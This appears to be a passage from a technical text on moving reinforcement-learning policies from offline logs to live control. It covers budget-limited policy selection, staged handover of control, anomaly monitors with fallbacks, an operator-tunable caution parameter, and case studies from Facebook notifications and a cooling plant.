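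*Adaptive Policy Selection and Fine-Tuning under Interaction Budgets for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared these uses on four simulated walking and running robots, with four logs for each. Four algorithms, with four settings each, produced 16 candidate policies per log. A score of 0 corresponds to a random policy, and 100 to the best policy that fine-tuning any candidate within the budget would have produced.

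| Use of the trials | 160,000 steps | 320,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None: keep the policy with the best offline estimate | 31.0 | 29.4 |
| Fine-tune that policy | 36.7 | 55.0 |
| Test all 16 equally and keep the best | 78.5 | 75.1 |
| Switch between candidates while fine-tuning | 85.0 | 82.6 |

(Scores for unchanged policies fall with the larger budget because 100 then stands for a better policy.)

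The method in the last row fine-tunes one candidate at a time, in rounds of 10,000 training steps and 10,000 testing steps. It starts with the candidate that has the best offline estimate. After each round, it forecasts how that candidate's return might change over the remaining budget, and switches to another if the optimistic end of the forecast is no longer the highest among the candidates.

Most of the improvement came from choosing a better policy. Testing alone raised the average score from 31.0 to 78.5, while fine-tuning the offline favourite added less than 6 points at the smaller budget. But results varied widely between logs. On a Hopper log of random actions, none of the 16 candidates performed well, and fine-tuning the offline favourite gave 57.6, compared with 3.8 from testing. On a log of medium and expert walking, testing found a policy that scored 100, while fine-tuning the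 offline favourite lowered its score from 22.7 to 6.1.

Bozkurt and colleagues did not test an obvious alternative, which is to try all the candidates briefly and spend the rest of the budget fine-tuning the best one. Their results therefore show that fine-tuning whichever policy the offline estimates favour is unwise, but not how much constantly switching between candidates contributes.

Three of the same researchers extended the work to 23 datasets and a budget of a million steps. Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, dropped the offline estimates entirely because they can be so inaccurate. Their new method fits a straight line to each candidate's recent results, forecasts a value $\tilde v$ with an uncertainty $\tilde s$, and trains the candidate with the smallest

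$$\frac{v^* - \tilde v}{\tilde s}$$

where $v^*$ is the best result so far. If the best is 60, a candidate with a forecast of 55 ± 5 scores 1.0 and one with a forecast of 40 ± 30 scores 0.67, so the second gets the next round. The method averaged 82.3, compared with 64.3 for fine-tuning one randomly chosen candidate and 63.1 for dividing the budget equally among all 16. Its weakest results were on a swimming robot and a four-legged one, where candidates can go a long time without any sign of improvement and the method may use up its budget looking for one that does.

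These budgets suit simulators and perhaps large fleets of robots. A building whose controller makes a decision every five minutes would take a year and a half to reach 160,000 steps and more than nine years to reach a million. Its owner should use nearly all her trials to choose and check a policy rather than fine-tune it. Fine-tuning also changes the policy, so trials of an earlier version are weaker evidence about the current one.

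### Handing over control in stages

Teams usually give a new policy more control in steps, because each step can reveal problems that the previous one could not.

| Stage | Problems it can reveal | Problems it will miss |
|---|---|---|
| The policy runs, but nobody acts on its output | Missing readings, crashes, impossible settings, frequent disagreement with the operator | Everything its own actions would cause |
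| It advises an operator, who decides | Advice that an expert considers dangerous; recommendations people ignore | Effects of the advice the operator rejects |
| It controls the system within narrow limits, with a fallback controller | Real effects of small departures from past practice | Effects of larger departures |
| It controls a small, randomly chosen share of cases | Average gain or harm compared with the old policy | Rare failures; effects that appear only when everyone is under the new policy |
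| Wider use | Seasonal problems, equipment changes, rare failures | Whatever the monitoring doesn't measure |

The first stage is safe because the policy doesn't control the equipment, but for the same reason it can't show what the policy's actions would do. If the policy proposes 44°F at 14:05 and the operator sets 42°F, the readings at 14:10 show the effect of 42°F. A year of this would test the software thoroughly but not how well the policy performs when its actions are carried out. The advice stage has a similar weakness, since an operator may accept only the recommendations she already agrees with, and the data would then still reflect her usual decisions.

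A fast fallback limits the harm of each mistake, like the expert who takes over in Ross and colleagues' milder bound. But the fallback has to work from whatever state the new policy leaves the system in. For example, the old rules may never have had to cool a building that was already 5°F too warm. The engineer should deliberately trigger the handover in mild conditions before relying on it in a heatwave.

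A trial can limit the new policy to a small share of decisions only when there are many of them. A service that makes a million decisions a day can give the new policy 1%, and if that policy causes harm once in 1,000 decisions, about ten harms will occur on the first day. A single building has to alternate between the old and new controllers instead, for example by switching every day.

Before each stage begins, the team should write down the conditions for ending it. People who check the results repeatedly and stop as soon as they look significant will often be misled by chance. With ten evenly spaced checks at the 5% level, two equally good policies will appear to differ at some point about 19% of the time. Testing at 0.5% each time keeps the total risk of this error below 5%. That strict threshold makes sense for declaring an improvement, but a much weaker one is reasonable for signs of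 harm, because a false alarm only means going back to the old controller for a few days.

### Detecting unfamiliar states

A monitor can compare the current readings with the log and hand control to the fallback when nothing in the log is similar. A simple version measures the distance from the current state to the nearest recorded one, with a threshold that only 1% of held-out states exceed. At 288 readings a day, that threshold would still cause about three false alarms a day. Requiring three unfamiliar readings in a row would remove many of them but delay the response by ten minutes.

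Distances also become less informative as sensors are added. With 50 independent readings, each scaled to a standard deviation of 1, two ordinary states are typically about 10 units apart. If one reading in one of those states moves five standard deviations from normal, the distance rises only to about 11.2, which is easy to miss. A separate range check on each sensor would catch this case but not an unusual combination of individually normal readings, such as a cold day with very high cooling demand.

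Some problems do not produce unusual readings. After a contractor replaces a chiller, temperatures and flows may stay within their usual ranges even though the same setting now has a different effect. A drifting sensor can report normal values when the room is too hot or too cold. A policy can also choose an action that the operator never took in an otherwise ordinary state, so the monitor has to check the action together with the state. Another common design is to train several models and treat disagreement between their predictions as a warning. But because the models all learned from the same log, they can agree on a wrong prediction.

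For these reasons, a monitor should also track outcomes. If the controller's model predicted 40 kWh and the meter keeps showing 46, something has changed, even if no individual reading looks strange.

### Letting the operator choose how far to depart

Swazinna, Udluft and Runkler (2022), in *User-Interactive Offline Reinforcement Learning*, leave the degree of caution to the person who runs the system. Most offline algorithms fix it during training, when nobody can test which value is right. Their algorithm, LION, trains one policy $\pi(s,\lambda)$ that takes the degree of freedom $\lambda$ as an additional input. During training, $\lambda$ varies between 0 and 1, and in simplified form the policy learns to maximise

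$$\sum_t \gamma^t\Big[\lambda\,\hat r_t - (1-\lambda)\,\lVert a_t - \beta(s_t)\rVert^2\Big]$$

where $\hat r_t$ is the lowest reward predicted by a group of learned models and $\beta$ is a clone of the old controller. At $\lambda = 0$ the policy copies past practice, and at $\lambda = 1$ it pursues the predicted reward alone. The operator starts at 0, raises $\lambda$ a little at a time, and goes back as soon as performance drops or she dislikes what she sees.

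The researchers tested LION on 16 datasets from a simulator that imitates common difficulties of industrial control, such as hidden variables and delayed effects. As $\lambda$ increased, performance usually rose to a single peak and then fell, so stopping at the first drop worked well. At some value of $\lambda$, LION matched or beat the best earlier algorithm on 13 of the 16 datasets. Training separate policies with different degrees of caution was less useful, because neighbouring settings could produce very different behaviour.

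This would be harder in a real plant, because the operator can't measure each setting precisely. If several neighbouring settings were equally good, noise alone would usually make one look worse than the best so far within two steps, and she would stop far too early. Each step therefore needs enough trials to detect a meaningful difference, and at 0.05 per step there could be twenty steps. Larger steps with longer trials seem more practical. Even without precise measurements, an operator is more likely to allow the first step if she can return to familiar behaviour at once.

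### Sending notifications at Facebook

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, drawing on a 2019 paper about Facebook's Horizon platform, describes how the platform used reinforcement learning to decide whether to send or drop each notification. The existing system scored notifications with supervised learning and missed long-delayed effects, such as people gradually losing interest.

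The team first used the log to check whether the problem needed reinforcement learning. If nothing in the state helps predict the next state, a supervised score is enough. If no part of the state is both affected by the action and predictive of the reward, estimating each action's immediate return is enough.

The old system had recorded the probability of each choice along with its outcome, so importance sampling didn't have to rely on estimated probabilities. Six estimators scored each new policy on the log before any user saw it. The policy learned a Q-function for the two actions and sent a notification with probability

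$$\pi(\text{send}\mid s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(Q(s,\text{send}) - Q(s,\text{drop}))}}$$

When the Q-value for sending is 1 higher than the Q-value for not sending, the policy has a 73% chance of sending. The reward penalized every notification, and a feedback controller adjusted the sending threshold to keep the overall rate close to the old system's. This made the comparison fairer, because the new policy could not raise activity simply by sending more.

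The team then gave the new policy a fraction of the traffic, with some random exploration, and retrained it every day on the data it produced. At first it did no better than the old system. Its results improved as its own decisions replaced the old system's in the training data, and it eventually raised activity and what Facebook counts as meaningful interactions. A team that judged the policy on its first few days would have dropped the project. But because the policy kept changing, the trial evaluated the whole procedure of daily retraining more than any single version.

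According to the same survey, YouTube limited a new policy's authority by letting it only nominate candidate videos, which a separate model ranked together with nominations from other systems. In a live test, training the recommender to account for several videos appearing at once raised watch time by 0.85%. If the standard deviation of watch time between users equals its average, detecting a gain that small takes about 217,000 users in each group. YouTube can easily find that many users, but the owner of one building can't run a test of comparable size.

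Random assignment in a first trial also makes the next evaluation easier. Alves, Laurentino and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision-support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments*, use the logs of completed A/B tests, where the assignment probabilities are known, to decide whether a policy that adapts to each person is worth trying. In their simulations of one-step decisions, the adaptive policy was worth trying when people differed in how they responded to the options, and brought little benefit otherwise. They warn that the offline estimate describes a fixed rule, whereas an adaptive policy keeps changing as it learns. The same caution applies to Horizon's daily retraining.

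### Taking turns in a cooling plant

Luo and colleagues could not test their cooling controller on just 1% of a building, so they alternated it daily with the old rule-based controller for three months at each site. Because a week has an odd number of days, each controller ran on every day of the week once every two weeks.

The useful sample was small despite some 26,000 five-minute records per site. Three months give each controller about 45 days. Suppose daily energy use still varies by 10% after allowing for weather and load, and the days are independent. The 95% margin of error for the difference is then

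$$1.96 \times 10\% \times \sqrt{\frac{2}{45}} \approx 4\%$$

Savings of 9% and 13% would stand out clearly, but a saving of 3% would not.

Daily switching can also bias the comparison towards the new controller, which can save energy in the evening by letting the building warm up slightly and leaving the old rules to cool it down after the switch. Discarding the two hours after each switch keeps most of that extra cooling from counting against the old rules, but the evening's saving would still count in the new controller's favour. An evaluator should therefore also compare the state of the building at each handover.

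Slower effects need longer turns. Daily switching could not measure the savings from a better starting order for the chillers, because that order could change only rarely. Turns of a week or more would come closer to measuring them, but three months contain only about thirteen weeks, so a single heatwave could determine the result.

The facility managers wanted to see a match within a few weeks, but three weeks of alternation would give each controller only about ten days, and the margin of error, under the same assumptions, would be about 9%. A trial that short would reveal a disastrous controller, but one that wastes 5% could easily appear to match the old one.
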